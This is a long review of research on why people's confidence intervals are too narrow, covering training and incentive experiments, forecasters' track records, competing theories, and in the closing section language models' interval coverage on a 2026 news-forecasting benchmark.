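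Other experiments also found that training carries over unevenly. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions and told them after each session how well calibrated they had been. Their calibration improved, and the improvement carried over modestly to several related probability tasks but not to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern, so the limited transfer was probably not due to a lack of practice. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before the training.

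Practising with a different question format may also help. Haran reports in his dissertation that people gave better calibrated ordinary intervals after using bins, even when the two questions were unrelated. This is stronger evidence than the increase in interval width that he and his colleagues published, but Hu and Simmons looked for a lasting effect and did not find one.

The best long-term evidence comes from people predicting events rather than estimating numbers. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studied forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored for four years. Forecasters who received less than an hour of training had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than a control group's. Because the tournaments had a control group and a variety of real political questions, this is stronger evidence that training transfers than a test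 taken a few days after a course. But forecasters can improve their Brier scores by knowing more about which events will happen as well as by being better calibrated, and the result does not show that the same training would widen anyone's intervals.

### Raising the cost of being wrong

People may give narrow ranges because nothing depends on them. Being asked for an interval in a psychology experiment is unusual, and participants might be more careful if they had to act on their answers. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* (Mannes and Moore, 2013) measured overconfidence without asking for intervals, by looking at how far people shifted a single estimate when overestimating had worse consequences than underestimating, or the reverse.

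Suppose someone's best estimate of tomorrow's temperature is 60°F, and her uncertainty is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10°F. If the penalty for each degree too high is three times the penalty for each degree too low, she should report her 25th percentile, which is about 53°F. The less certain she is, the further below 60°F her report should be. If she reports 57°F, she is acting as though her standard deviation were only about 4.5°F.

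Mannes and Moore found that people adjusted their estimates less than they should have, given how much they knew, because of their confidence in those estimates. Mandelkern argues that people misunderstand what a 90% interval is. That can't explain overprecision in a task that never mentions intervals, but it may explain part of the shortfall when researchers do ask for them.

According to Ferretti and colleagues, Blavatskyy (2009) found that people showed less confidence in their knowledge when they had to bet on it under a method that rewarded honest answers. The equivalent for intervals would be to pay people according to their interval score on every question, but experimenters have rarely done this. Kelly and Mandel's analysts, for example, received only a certificate for completing the course.

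Ferretti and colleagues came closer in the Turin experiment. They explained a scoring rule for probability distributions to the students and promised €100 to whoever scored best. But a single prize can weaken the incentive to answer honestly that a proper score provides. Since only first place wins money, a student may improve her chances by giving narrow ranges and hoping to be lucky. The experiment also cannot show whether the prize made any difference, because all the students competed for it.

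Even an ideal payment scheme could correct only part of the error. It would give people a reason to report ranges that match their beliefs, but it would not correct beliefs that are too confident.

### How strongly the error resists correction

Researchers often describe overprecision as resistant to correction. That is fair for warnings and second thoughts, but too strong for feedback and training.

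| Intervention | Effect on intervals | Evidence that the gain lasts or carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and early training (Alpert and Raiffa) | Little | None |
| Counterarguments and hypothetical bets (both Ferretti studies) | Little or none | None |
| Stretching the range and asking again (Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt) | Larger gain | None |
| More practice with the subject (Hansson and colleagues) | No gain in calibration, in a small experiment | None |
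| Feedback on intervals for time series (Bolger and Önkal-Atay) | Significant gain | Carried over to new series of the same kind |
| A course of three to four hours (Kelly and Mandel) | Large but incomplete gain, without a control group | Carried over to a new subject within days, but not to true-or-false questions |

None of these experiments shows that people still gave better intervals months later, on unfamiliar subjects and without further feedback. Nor do they show how much of the error would remain if people both practised on similar questions and earned money for every answer under a proper scoring rule.

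## Track records of professional forecasters

Most training experiments are short, but some professionals forecast the same kind of number for years and make decisions that depend on it. If repeated outcomes and real consequences were enough to correct overprecision, these forecasters' intervals should be close to calibrated.

### Finance executives and the stock market

Every quarter, Duke University surveys senior finance executives at American companies, most of them chief financial officers. It asks them to forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. Executives give the return they expect, a low value that they think the return has a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. These low and high values form an 80% interval.

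In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) examined 13,346 stock market forecasts that executives gave in 40 surveys between June 2001 and March 2011. The executives' intervals contained the actual return 36.3% of the time, compared with 57% for Soll and Klayman's participants, who answered a similar pair of questions about historical dates. Returns fell below the executives' ranges about as often as above them, so the misses were not simply due to optimism about shares.

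The executives' ranges were 14.5 percentage points wide on average. Between 1950 and 2011, the middle 80% of one-year returns covered 42.2 points. The executives' expected returns had no reliable relation to the actual ones, so an ability to predict the market can't justify their narrower ranges. They widened their ranges when option prices implied a more volatile market, but not by enough. Coverage was 51% in the calmer half of the surveys and 23% in the more volatile half.

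Ben-David and colleagues also checked whether the executives' ranges were too narrow because they were bad with numbers. They asked how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it every year. The answer is 20, and 54% of the executives came within a year of it without a calculator. Those who were further off did not give narrower ranges for the market.

The executives' ranges were also too narrow when they forecast returns at their own companies. In one survey, they gave ranges for the return on their companies' investments that year, which implied a standard deviation of about 5%. As a rough benchmark, the standard deviation of the return on invested capital at public companies was 36.5%. Executives who gave narrow ranges for the market tended to give narrow ranges for their own projects too.

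This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. About 334 executives answered each survey, all forecasting the same return, so the 13,346 forecasts cover only 40 outcomes. Executives could all miss at once, as in early 2008, when none of 280 ranges contained the following year's return. The outcomes also overlap, because years beginning in March and June share nine months. Allowing for the overlap, Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error of the coverage at 7.8 points. Coverage in a more typical decade could plausibly be between about 20% and 50%, but 80% is implausible.

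### How much executives widen their ranges after a miss

Some executives answered the survey many times, so researchers can see how they responded to a miss. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to 2017 and used 14,800 forecasts from identifiable executives. Coverage had not improved. It was 31.5% over the whole period and 24% in the surveys after mid-2011.

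Boutros and colleagues had 4,643 cases with an executive's range, the actual return, and the same executive's new range a year later. Executives whose range had missed the actual return widened it by 2.0 points on average, from 12.3 to 14.3. To match the historical spread of returns, which the researchers put at 40.6 points, these executives would have had to widen it by 28.3 points, so they made about 7% of the necessary adjustment.

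The paper's conclusion gives a larger figure, 7.5 points, but this is the difference between executives who missed and those who did not. Most of it arises because executives whose range contained the return narrowed their next range by 5.6 points. Some of that narrowing might have happened anyway, because an unusually wide range is more likely to contain the return and the next one tends to be closer to normal. In a separate analysis that allows for this, a miss made the next range 1.2 points wider than a hit did.

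Hits therefore undo much of what executives learn from misses. Before statistical adjustment, ranges widened by 1.6 points after a miss and narrowed by 2.7 points after a hit. Misses were more than twice as common, so the average range grew by about 0.4 points a year. At that pace, ranges would take more than 60 years to reach the historical width.

The executives' responses also varied widely around these averages. Only about half of those who missed gave a wider range the next time. Executives whose first few ranges averaged under 10 points widened their range by 0.3 points after a later miss, while those who started above 20 points widened theirs by 7.4. One executive saw the market rise above her range in five surveys during 2012 and 2013. Each time, she raised the lower bound and left the upper bound almost unchanged, so her range became narrower.

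Experience did not fix the problem either. Executives widened their ranges by about 3 points after a miss on their first response, but this effect had disappeared by the ninth. The executive who answered most often, with 44 forecasts, began with a range of 5 points. Her average width rose to 13 points over the next 17 forecasts and was still about 13 at the end.

### A model of slow learning

Boutros and colleagues explain the small adjustments with a model based on Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new data. In its simplest version, an executive knows the average return but is unsure of the variance, which is the average squared distance of returns from that average. After each new return she revises her belief:

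new variance = (n × old variance + d²) / (n + 1)

Here d is the distance of the new return from the average, and n is the strength of her belief, measured in the years of data it is worth. (The paper uses two parameters, α and β, where n is 2α and the old variance is β/α.)

Suppose an executive's 80% range is 12.3 points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points and a variance of 21.5. If the next return is 17 points from the average, roughly the actual standard deviation of annual returns, then the squared distance from the average (d²) is 289.

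- If her belief is worth 5 years of data, the new variance is (5 × 21.5 + 289) / 6 = 66, and her range widens to 21.5 points.
- If it is worth 34 years, the new variance is (34 × 21.5 + 289) / 35 = 29, and her range widens to only 14.3 points.

The result with 34 years matches the average adjustment in the survey. In the model's terms, executives respond to a miss as if they had already watched the market for that long and found it far less volatile than it is. Each further return adds one to n, so later misses have less effect.

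The model predicts the direction of these changes correctly but their size poorly. Raising n from 34 to 42 reduces the weight of a new return by only about a fifth, whereas the executives' adjustments shrank to nothing by the ninth response. In the model, for a given n, the same return also widens a narrow range by more points than a wide one, which is the opposite of what the executives did. The model fits only if those with the narrowest ranges also held their beliefs most firmly, which the survey did not measure. It also doesn't explain why executives start out believing that the market is so calm, when anyone can look up its past returns.

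### Weather forecasters

The best-known professionals with calibrated intervals are American weather forecasters. Murphy and Winkler studied four forecasters at the National Weather Service's Denver office, who averaged 26 years of experience, in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974). They then repeated the experiment with five forecasters in Milwaukee and compared the two offices in *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting* (1975). The forecasters predicted high and low temperatures 12 to 36 hours ahead during their normal shifts.

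Two of the Denver forecasters and three of the Milwaukee forecasters built intervals by repeated halving. A forecaster named her median for the temperature, divided the range below it into two equally likely parts, divided the outer part again in the same way, and then repeated these steps above the median. These points gave her a 50% interval and a 75% interval. In Denver, forecasters were also told to check that the actual temperature seemed equally likely to fall inside or outside the 50% interval, and three times as likely to fall inside the 75% interval as outside it.

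| | Denver | Milwaukee |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 132 | 432 |
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 45.5% | 53.9% |
| Coverage of 75% intervals | 73.5% | 79.4% |
| Average width of 75% intervals | 11.7°F | 10.1°F |
| Average width of 75% intervals based on past weather | 24.2°F | 23.7°F |

The intervals were both calibrated and narrow, less than half as wide as ranges based on the previous five years' temperatures for the same month. The Milwaukee intervals were slightly too wide, which is rare in this field.

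The other four forecasters did worse. They estimated the probability that the temperature would fall within ranges of 5°F and 9°F centred on their own best guess. In Denver, they gave the narrower range an average probability of 60%, but it contained the temperature 46% of the time. They gave the wider range 80%, and it contained the temperature 66% of the time. The errors in Milwaukee were about half as large. In the laboratory, people usually do better at judging ranges than at producing them, although Hu and Simmons's football fans were also overconfident about ranges centred on their own predictions. Denver had only two forecasters per task, so the difference in results there could simply reflect who did each task.

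The main weakness of these experiments is that all the intervals came from five forecasters. The halving method may have helped them, and they never gave 90% intervals, where errors in the laboratory tend to be larger. However, *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) found that weather forecasters' probabilities were also reliable in their routine work, which had included public forecasts of the chance of rain since 1965.

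It is less clear how the forecasters became so good. Murphy and Winkler found no systematic improvement between the first and second halves of each person's forecasts, so the forecasters had probably learned to judge their own uncertainty before the experiment. The forecaster who did best had only a year and a half of experience, the least of the nine.

### Experts who advise on technical risks

Governments and companies often need estimates of quantities that nobody has measured, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt. To get them, analysts can use structured expert elicitation, in which they question several experts by a fixed procedure and combine the answers. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes the best-known version, devised by the mathematician Roger Cooke. Experts usually give three values for each quantity, which they think the true value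 has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. The lowest and highest values form a 90% interval.

The experts also answer calibration questions, which are questions from their field whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. Ideally these would be predictions about the subject of the study, but that is rarely possible, so analysts mostly use existing data that the experts have not seen. A statistical test then compares how often the truth fell below, between and above each expert's three values with how often it should have.

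*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) reports the results of 49 such studies since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Only 140 of the experts (26%) passed the test at the usual 5% level, which 95% of perfectly calibrated experts should pass. Experts can fail because their ranges are too narrow or because their estimates are consistently too high or too low. But the test is lenient, because the average study had only about 12 calibration questions. An expert whose 90% intervals missed four of 12 answers, two above and two below, would still pass.

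Groups of experts can be much better calibrated than their members, depending on how analysts combine the answers. When Cooke averaged the experts' probability distributions with equal weights, the combined distribution failed the test in only two of the 49 studies. When he averaged the bounds of their ranges, it failed in 28. Suppose one expert's range is 0 to 10 and another's is 20 to 30. Averaging the bounds gives 10 to 20, which is no wider than either expert's range, while averaging the distributions gives a range that covers most of both. Averaging the distributions therefore widens the combined range when experts disagree, which offsets some of each expert's overprecision.

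Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on the calibration questions. It failed in three studies, and its distributions were much sharper than those produced by weighting experts equally. This comparison favours his method, though, because it was tested on the same questions used to set the weights.

### Why some professionals do better

The three groups differ in how many outcomes they see, how soon they see them and how similar the questions are.

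| | Finance executives | Weather forecasters | Experts in elicitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | At most four a year, for overlapping periods | Two temperatures per forecasting shift | About 12 calibration questions per study |
| Delay | One year | 12 to 36 hours | Varies, and the main questions may stay open for years |
| Similarity | Same index every time | Same temperatures in the same city | Different quantities in one field |
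| Calibration | Poor | Good | Poor for most individuals |

This pattern agrees with laboratory studies in which feedback on similar questions improved people's intervals. But similar questions are not enough, since the executives forecast the same index every time and still gave ranges that were too narrow. Ten years of results would give an executive strong evidence of this, if she kept count, so a shortage of outcomes does not fully explain the problem. With coverage of 36%, she should expect about six of her ten 80% intervals to miss, while a calibrated forecaster would miss six or more less than 1% of the time. The delay may matter more, because after a year she may not remember what range she gave. A weather forecaster learns the outcome the next day, while she still remembers the reasons for her forecast.

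But none of these studies had a control group, so feedback is only one possible explanation. Tomorrow's temperature may be easier to put a range on than stock returns, which can vary little for years before a crash. People who judge uncertainty badly may also leave weather forecasting, or never enter it. Usually only 5% to 8% of the executives Duke contacted replied, although Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that overconfident executives were more likely to reply.

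The effect of real stakes is even harder to judge, because nobody recorded what the forecasters stood to gain or lose from their intervals. Executives have a lot at stake in their companies' decisions, but they could answer the survey anonymously and probably faced no consequences for a miss. At work, they may even benefit from sounding certain. Weather forecasters publish their predictions, and anyone with a thermometer can check them.

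## Theories of why people's intervals are too narrow, and their tests

Students, executives and many technical experts give ranges that are too narrow, and psychologists have proposed several explanations. A good theory should also explain why people are better at judging a range than producing one, why more experience of a subject often doesn't help, and why people give ranges of similar width whatever confidence level researchers ask for.

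### Remembering only a few cases

*The naïve intuitive statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) attributes overly narrow intervals to naive sampling, in which people recall a few cases accurately but assume the whole population resembles those cases.

Suppose someone has to give a range for the population of Burma. She knows that Burma is in Asia, thinks of four other Asian countries whose populations she remembers, and bases her range on their spread. For a 50% range, she picks bounds that contain the middle two. If someone else proposes a range and asks how likely it is to contain Burma's population, she counts how many of her four countries fall inside it.

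The number of remembered cases limits how often such ranges can be right. Suppose that she remembers n cases and uses the lowest and highest as her bounds. If the unknown case comes from the same population, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the cases are put in order. It falls outside her range only if it comes first or last, which has a probability of 2/(n + 1). Therefore:

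chance that the range contains the truth = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

This is 50% for three cases, 67% for five, and 90% only at 19, which is more than most people can keep in mind at once. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013), in *Naïve Point Estimation*, cite an estimate that short-term memory holds about four items, give or take two. With two to six cases, the formula gives 33% to 71%, close to the 30% to 60% that psychologists usually find for 90% intervals.

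Small samples tend to have less spread than the population, because a few cases seldom include the extremes, and their centre is usually some way from the population's. Hansson and colleagues calculated how this affects 50% intervals based on four cases. The small spread alone reduces coverage from 50% to 39%, and the displaced centre reduces it further to 34%. The 50% intervals given by Alpert and Raiffa's participants had almost the same coverage, about 33%.

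These figures can be checked with a normal distribution, where a correct 50% range extends 0.67 standard deviations either side of the centre. A range three-quarters as wide extends 0.51 and covers 39%. The average of four cases typically misses the population average by half a standard deviation, which makes the typical distance between the centre of the range and the truth √(1 + ¼) = 1.12 times as large. Dividing 0.51 by 1.12 gives 0.45, which corresponds to a coverage of 35%. However, the factor of three-quarters strictly applies to the variance, not the width. With that correction, the narrower range would cover 44%, and the error in the average would reduce this to 40%, so the theory explains a little less of the error than the published figures suggest.

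Hansson and colleagues also tested the theory in a simulation with the populations of 188 countries. In each round, a computer picked a country, drew a few others from the same continent and used their populations to build ranges for the first country's population. With three countries in the sample, the ranges meant to contain the answer 100% of the time did so only about half the time, as the formula predicts. The computer then drew a new sample and used it to estimate the probability that each range was right. These estimates were close to the share of ranges that actually contained the answer. A range built from a small sample tends to be too narrow, but the share of a small sample that falls inside a fixed range is correct on average.

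They then gave 40 students the same task. Half produced 50%, 75% and 100% ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 120 ranges each. The other half judged the probability that these ranges contained the true population, and afterwards produced ranges of their own. Students were much less overconfident when they judged ranges than when they produced them. When the second group produced ranges, they were about as overconfident as the first group.

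The theory predicted almost no overconfidence among the judges, but their estimates were still about 10 percentage points too high. Hansson and colleagues think the two groups may have remembered many of the same countries. A judge who thinks of exactly the cases that a range came from will find it as convincing as the person who produced it did.

Naive sampling also predicts that experience will not help much, as in the small experiment with invented companies, because people recall only a few cases at a time. Lindskog and colleagues found further support in four experiments on single estimates. When most values in a population are very low or very high, a sample of four still tends to look as if values cluster in the middle. Participants sometimes guessed values that they had shown they knew were the least likely, as they would if they relied on a few recalled cases.

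The theory has more trouble explaining why people do better when they name each bound separately. If someone recalls a new set of n cases for each bound, the truth still has a 1/(n + 1) chance of falling below the lower bound and the same chance of falling above the upper one, so coverage hardly changes. But in Soll and Klayman's experiment, coverage rose considerably. For the theory to explain this rise, people would have to look for low cases when naming the lower bound and high cases when naming the upper one. Juslin has described the model as remarkably successful, though his group ran all of these tests.

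### Starting from a first guess

An older theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1974, is that people start from a value, called an anchor, and don't move far enough from it. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

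When people give a range, they may anchor on their own best guess. To estimate how many foreign cars the United States imported in 1968, someone might use the country's population, the number of people per car, how long cars last and the foreign share of the market. If the estimate is 900,000, they may add and subtract a few hundred thousand to get a range, even though every step of the calculation was uncertain.

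Anchoring could also explain why people are better at judging ranges than at producing them. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people asked for a probability start from 50% rather than from a best guess, which makes their answers too moderate. In their experiment, events that people gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time, whereas another group's 80% ranges contained the true value about 52% of the time.

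If a first guess keeps the bounds too close together, writing that guess down should make ranges narrower, or at least no wider. Block and Harper tested this in six experiments in *Overconfidence in Estimation*. Some participants wrote down their own estimate before giving a range, and others saw someone else's estimate first. The table shows results for unfamiliar quantities, such as the area of Singapore, from two experiments with 20 to 25 people in each group.

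| Requested level | Coverage with no estimate | Coverage after writing one's own | Coverage after seeing someone else's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.0% | 46.7% | 32.9% |
| 90% | 34.8% | 45.2% | 30.8% |

Writing down an estimate first increased coverage, whereas a simple anchoring theory predicts a decrease. Seeing someone else's estimate pulled people's ranges towards it, so anchoring did occur, but it did not reliably reduce coverage. People also paid little attention to the requested confidence level. Among those who started without an estimate, the upper bound was typically three to four times the lower bound, whether they were asked for a 50% or a 90% interval.

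Block and Harper suspect that people make a first guess even when not asked to. In another experiment, they told participants to think of a best guess without writing it down, and coverage was the same as with no instruction. Writing down a guess may remind people how little they know. On a ten-point scale, people rated their ability to estimate the answer at 3.5 after writing down a guess, 4.3 without writing one, and 5.1 after seeing someone else's.

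Bruza, Welsh and colleagues (2011), in *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?*, also found that 307 Australian students gave wider ranges after a first guess. They suggest that round numbers are partly responsible. Someone who thinks in hundreds might give a range of 100 to 200, but if she has already written 100 as her best guess, she may give 0 to 200 instead. If so, ranges should widen most among people who know little, since they round more. The evidence for this is weak. On questions about Australian football, ranges widened by about 60% among people with little knowledge and 80% among those with more, while on general knowledge questions, ranges widened more among people who knew less.

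Other experiments, including Mandel and colleagues', have found that giving a best estimate first has no effect on the width of people's ranges, and Bruza and colleagues cite one in which it made ranges narrower. People may well start from a guess, but anchoring on it is unlikely to be the main cause of overprecision, because making the guess more prominent usually leaves their ranges as wide as before or widens them.

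### Overlooking the ways one could be wrong

Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, argues more broadly that both people and artificial agents are too certain because they neglect many of the ways they could be wrong. Someone estimating the population of Spain may have recalled unrepresentative countries, but she may also be remembering an old figure or confusing Spain with Italy, and she can't widen her interval to allow for mistakes she hasn't thought of. Moore thinks this explains why the form of the question matters so much, presumably because some questions bring more possible errors to mind than others.

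If intervals are too narrow because people overlook ways they could be wrong, asking them to look for errors should widen their ranges. Asking for the two bounds in separate questions does widen them. But looking for explanations did not help Ferretti and colleagues' students, and in Hu and Simmons's studies, bins, which show people every possible value, tended to raise confidence. The theory could still be right if these methods didn't bring the right errors to mind, but that is hard to test without an independent measure of what people considered.

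### Knowing that one lacks knowledge, but not allowing for it

In the 1960s, Alpert and Raiffa urged their participants to "Admit what you don't know!" More recent experiments suggest that people can do this and still give distributions that are too narrow.

Suppose someone has to predict how long a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia takes to get to work. Commutes vary from person to person, which psychologists call aleatory uncertainty. She also doesn't know exactly how commutes in Philadelphia are distributed, which is epistemic uncertainty. To be calibrated, she has to allow for both, so her predicted distribution should be wider than the true distribution of commutes.

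This helps explain a seemingly paradoxical result. Moore, Carter and Yang (2015), in *Wide of the mark*, asked people to predict where balls would land after bouncing through rows of pegs. People's probabilities were more spread out than the actual results, but their ranges were still too narrow because the ranges were centred in the wrong place.

*Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) tested three possible causes. People might think the world varies less than it does, overestimate how well they know it, or recognise their ignorance without widening their distributions to reflect it.

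In the first experiment, 594 people assigned probabilities to bins for five quantities in randomly chosen American cities: commuting times, education, house prices, incomes and temperatures. Soll and colleagues gave about half of them the median for each city. Knowing the middle of the distribution should have made these people more certain.

The researchers measured how concentrated each distribution was with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. It is 0 when every bin has the same probability and 1 when a single bin has all of it:

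G = N/(N − 1) × (2A − 1)

N is the number of bins. A is the area under a curve that adds up the probabilities, starting with the most probable bin, with both axes running from 0 to 1. Soll and colleagues then calculated how concentrated each person's distribution should have been by keeping her ranking of the bins from most to least likely but replacing her probabilities with the true frequencies.

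| | People's distributions | True distributions | Needed for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median not given | 0.437 | 0.403 | 0.212 |
| Median given | 0.433 | 0.406 | 0.266 |

People's distributions were only slightly more concentrated than the true ones, so on average they had a fairly good idea of how much the world varies. But their distributions should have been much less concentrated, to allow for errors about the location and shape of the true distribution. The average overconfidence, which is half the difference between the first and last columns, was about 11 percentage points without the median and 8 with it. Having the median made people more accurate but didn't change how concentrated their distributions were.

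People might have failed to adjust because nothing drew their attention to what they didn't know. To test this, Soll and colleagues ran a second experiment with 672 people. They told some participants which bin was the most common only during the first half, and told others only during the second half. Participants who lost the information did not spread their probabilities more widely than the other groups did.

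A third experiment, with 960 people, separated the two kinds of uncertainty. One group estimated what share of workers in a city fell into the most common band of commuting times, whichever band that was. The other group picked the band they thought was most common, then gave the chance that a random worker fell into it. The second group's answers should have been lower, because they might have picked the wrong band. Suppose someone thinks the most common band contains 40% of workers but is only 70% sure she picked the right one. If she expects a wrong pick to contain 20%, she should answer 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% = 34%.

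Across all six quantities in the experiment, people's answers averaged 42% for the most common band and 41% for the band they had chosen. The true figures were 41% and 28%. People were nearly right for the most common band but overestimated the chance for their own choice by 13 points.

Some participants also rated how confident they were of identifying the most common band. Among those who were not at all confident, estimates for a chosen band were 14 points lower than estimates for the most common one, so they did take their ignorance into account. But among those who were extremely confident, estimates for a chosen band were 15 points higher, even though no band can contain more people than the most common one. Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average the two kinds of uncertainty instead of adding them. Someone who is confident of having picked the right band treats that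 as a reason to raise the probability, when at best it is a reason not to lower it.

The errors are unlikely to be explained by the fact that all the participants were online volunteers. They had to pass a comprehension test or a mathematics quiz, and more than a third of applicants failed the quiz. They also earned small bonuses based on versions of the Brier score, though participants in the first experiment did not see the formula. The bonuses did not remove the error, but without an unpaid group we cannot tell whether they reduced it.

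Naive sampling also doesn't easily explain these results. Each quantity in the first experiment had at least seven bins, and someone who used only four remembered cases could put probability in at most four of them. Her distribution would probably be much more concentrated than the true one, but most people's were only slightly more concentrated. They may have drawn on more than a few cases, or the bins may have encouraged them to spread their answers. The findings apply most clearly to quantities that vary from case to case, and less clearly to single facts such as Mozart's date of birth, where all the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge.

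### Preferring a useful answer

People may also give narrower ranges than they believe in because wide ranges are not much use. A friend who says she will arrive between noon and midnight is almost certainly right, but no one can plan dinner around that. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) propose that people trade accuracy against informativeness when they estimate a quantity. To study this trade-off, they asked people to rank estimates by preference.

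Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people give up confidence to stay informative. Their participants could choose how precise to make their answers, but often gave answers too precise to meet their own standard of confidence. This happened most when they knew little, because they then couldn't find an answer that was both informative and likely enough to be right. When they could say "don't know", they could avoid choosing between the two.

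This theory readily explains why the requested confidence level has so little effect on the width of people's ranges, since they choose a width that seems useful. It would also explain why they doubt their own 90% ranges when asked how likely they are to be right. People give up accuracy to make a range narrower and so more informative, but they have no reason to do so when estimating a probability, because a high probability is no more informative than a low one.

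### Whether narrow ranges can be reasonable

The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern use this trade-off to argue that narrow ranges can be sensible guesses. In their model, a false guess is worth nothing, and a true one is worth more if it rules out more of the possible answers:

expected value of a guess = P × J^r

Here P is the probability that the guess is true, r is the share of possible answers it rules out, and J is how much the person values informativeness. If J is 1, she cares only about being right.

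Suppose she divides the possible populations of Spain into ten bands. She gives 30% to the most likely band, 20% to each of its neighbours, 10% to each of the next two and 2% to each of the other five. With J equal to 4, her options are worth:

| Range | Chance of being right | Share ruled out | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten bands | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Middle five | 90% | 50% | 1.80 |
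| Middle three | 70% | 70% | 1.85 |
| Middle one | 30% | 90% | 1.04 |

Her true 90% interval covers five bands, but she does best by naming three. Even if her beliefs are perfectly calibrated, such ranges will be right only 70% of the time. Dorst and Mandelkern found in simulations that calibrated people begin to give overprecise ranges when J is about 3 or 4, which they consider a modest value. If three candidates have a 45%, 35% and 20% chance of winning an election, the best guess is to name only the favourite when J is about 6 or more.

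One objection is that people may have good reasons to give rough, informative answers in conversation, but they can still give a wider range when researchers explicitly ask for 90%. Dorst replies that overriding a useful habit may not be worth the effort for the small rewards that experiments offer. That would explain the mistake, but the ranges would still be wrong answers to the question.

A more serious problem is that people are overprecise even when a narrow range has no advantage. Hu and Simmons found this when football fans judged ranges around their predictions, and *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* reports it for people who gave single estimates. The preference for informative answers may therefore explain some of the error, but many people are also too certain of their beliefs. Paying people by their interval scores would help separate the two causes.

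Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, argues more generally that poor calibration doesn't prove irrationality. Suppose someone draws a coin from an urn of 60 double-headed and 40 double-tailed coins, then tosses it ten times. Before the draw, it is rational to give each toss a 60% chance of landing heads, but either all ten will land heads or none will, so a rational forecaster is certain to be badly calibrated on those ten tosses. Dorst argues that researchers should first work out how miscalibrated a rational person's answers would be on a particular test, then compare people's answers with that.

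He develops the argument mainly for questions with two possible answers and suggests that it extends to ranges. The argument is strongest when one surprise affects many forecasts, as when a market crash puts the return outside every executive's range. Errors on general knowledge questions about unrelated subjects are less likely to occur together. Misleading questions could still make rational people look overconfident on a particular test, but they don't easily explain why the error almost always goes in the same direction, on both easy and hard questions.

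### How the theories fit the evidence

These explanations are compatible. Someone can form too narrow a belief from a few remembered cases, fail to allow for her own ignorance, and then report an even narrower range because it sounds more useful. The preference for informative answers fits the four findings below best, but it cannot explain overprecision in tasks that don't reward narrow answers. Naive sampling makes the most exact predictions, but it implies that 90% ranges should be much wider than 50% ranges. That happened to some extent in the 2003 experiment with countries, but not in most others. Some of the entries are inferences from a theory's mechanism, because the published theories don't include every prediction.

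| Theory | People do better at judging ranges than producing them | More experience does not help | The requested level has little effect on width | Stretching a range and asking again partly helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, because the added width offsets the small sample |
| Anchoring | Yes, if people judging a range start from 50% | No clear prediction | Only if people stop adjusting at the same point whatever the level | Yes, because the stretched bounds become new anchors |
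| Preference for informative answers | Yes | Yes, if people use what they learn to give narrower ranges | Yes | Yes, but people may narrow the range again |
| Neglect of ways to be wrong | Yes, if judging a range brings more errors to mind | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Yes, because people see more extreme values |
| Averaging two kinds of uncertainty | No clear prediction | No, since better knowledge should reduce the error | No clear prediction | Yes, because stretching adds width that people leave out |

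## How often language models' intervals contain the truth

Language models also give ranges that are too narrow, but the size of the error varies even more than it does in people. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the share of 90% or 95% intervals that contained the truth ran from about 6% to 80%, depending on the model, the questions and what the model could look up.

### Forecasts of quantities in the news

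Forecasts make a good test because the answers can't be in a model's training data. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions from news articles, such as how far the supply of silver would fall short of demand in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after every model's training data ended. In the main test, models could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025 before giving a 90% interval. The table shows results for eight of the models, as of April 2026.

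| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

With 1,000 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so many neighbouring models are too close to rank. But chance can't explain why every model fell short of 90%.

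Some of the questions were easier than real forecasts. Of the three examples that Qin and Andriushchenko print, one asks how many deaths officials would have confirmed by October 2025 in the Air India crash, which happened that June. Another asks how much climate finance rich countries had agreed to provide by 2035, a figure they settled in November 2024. A model that found the right article could have given a narrow, correct range for either. If such questions are common, coverage on real forecasts is lower than the coverage in the table. Coverage was about 86% when models searched once and 65% when they searched five times, probably because they searched longer on harder questions.

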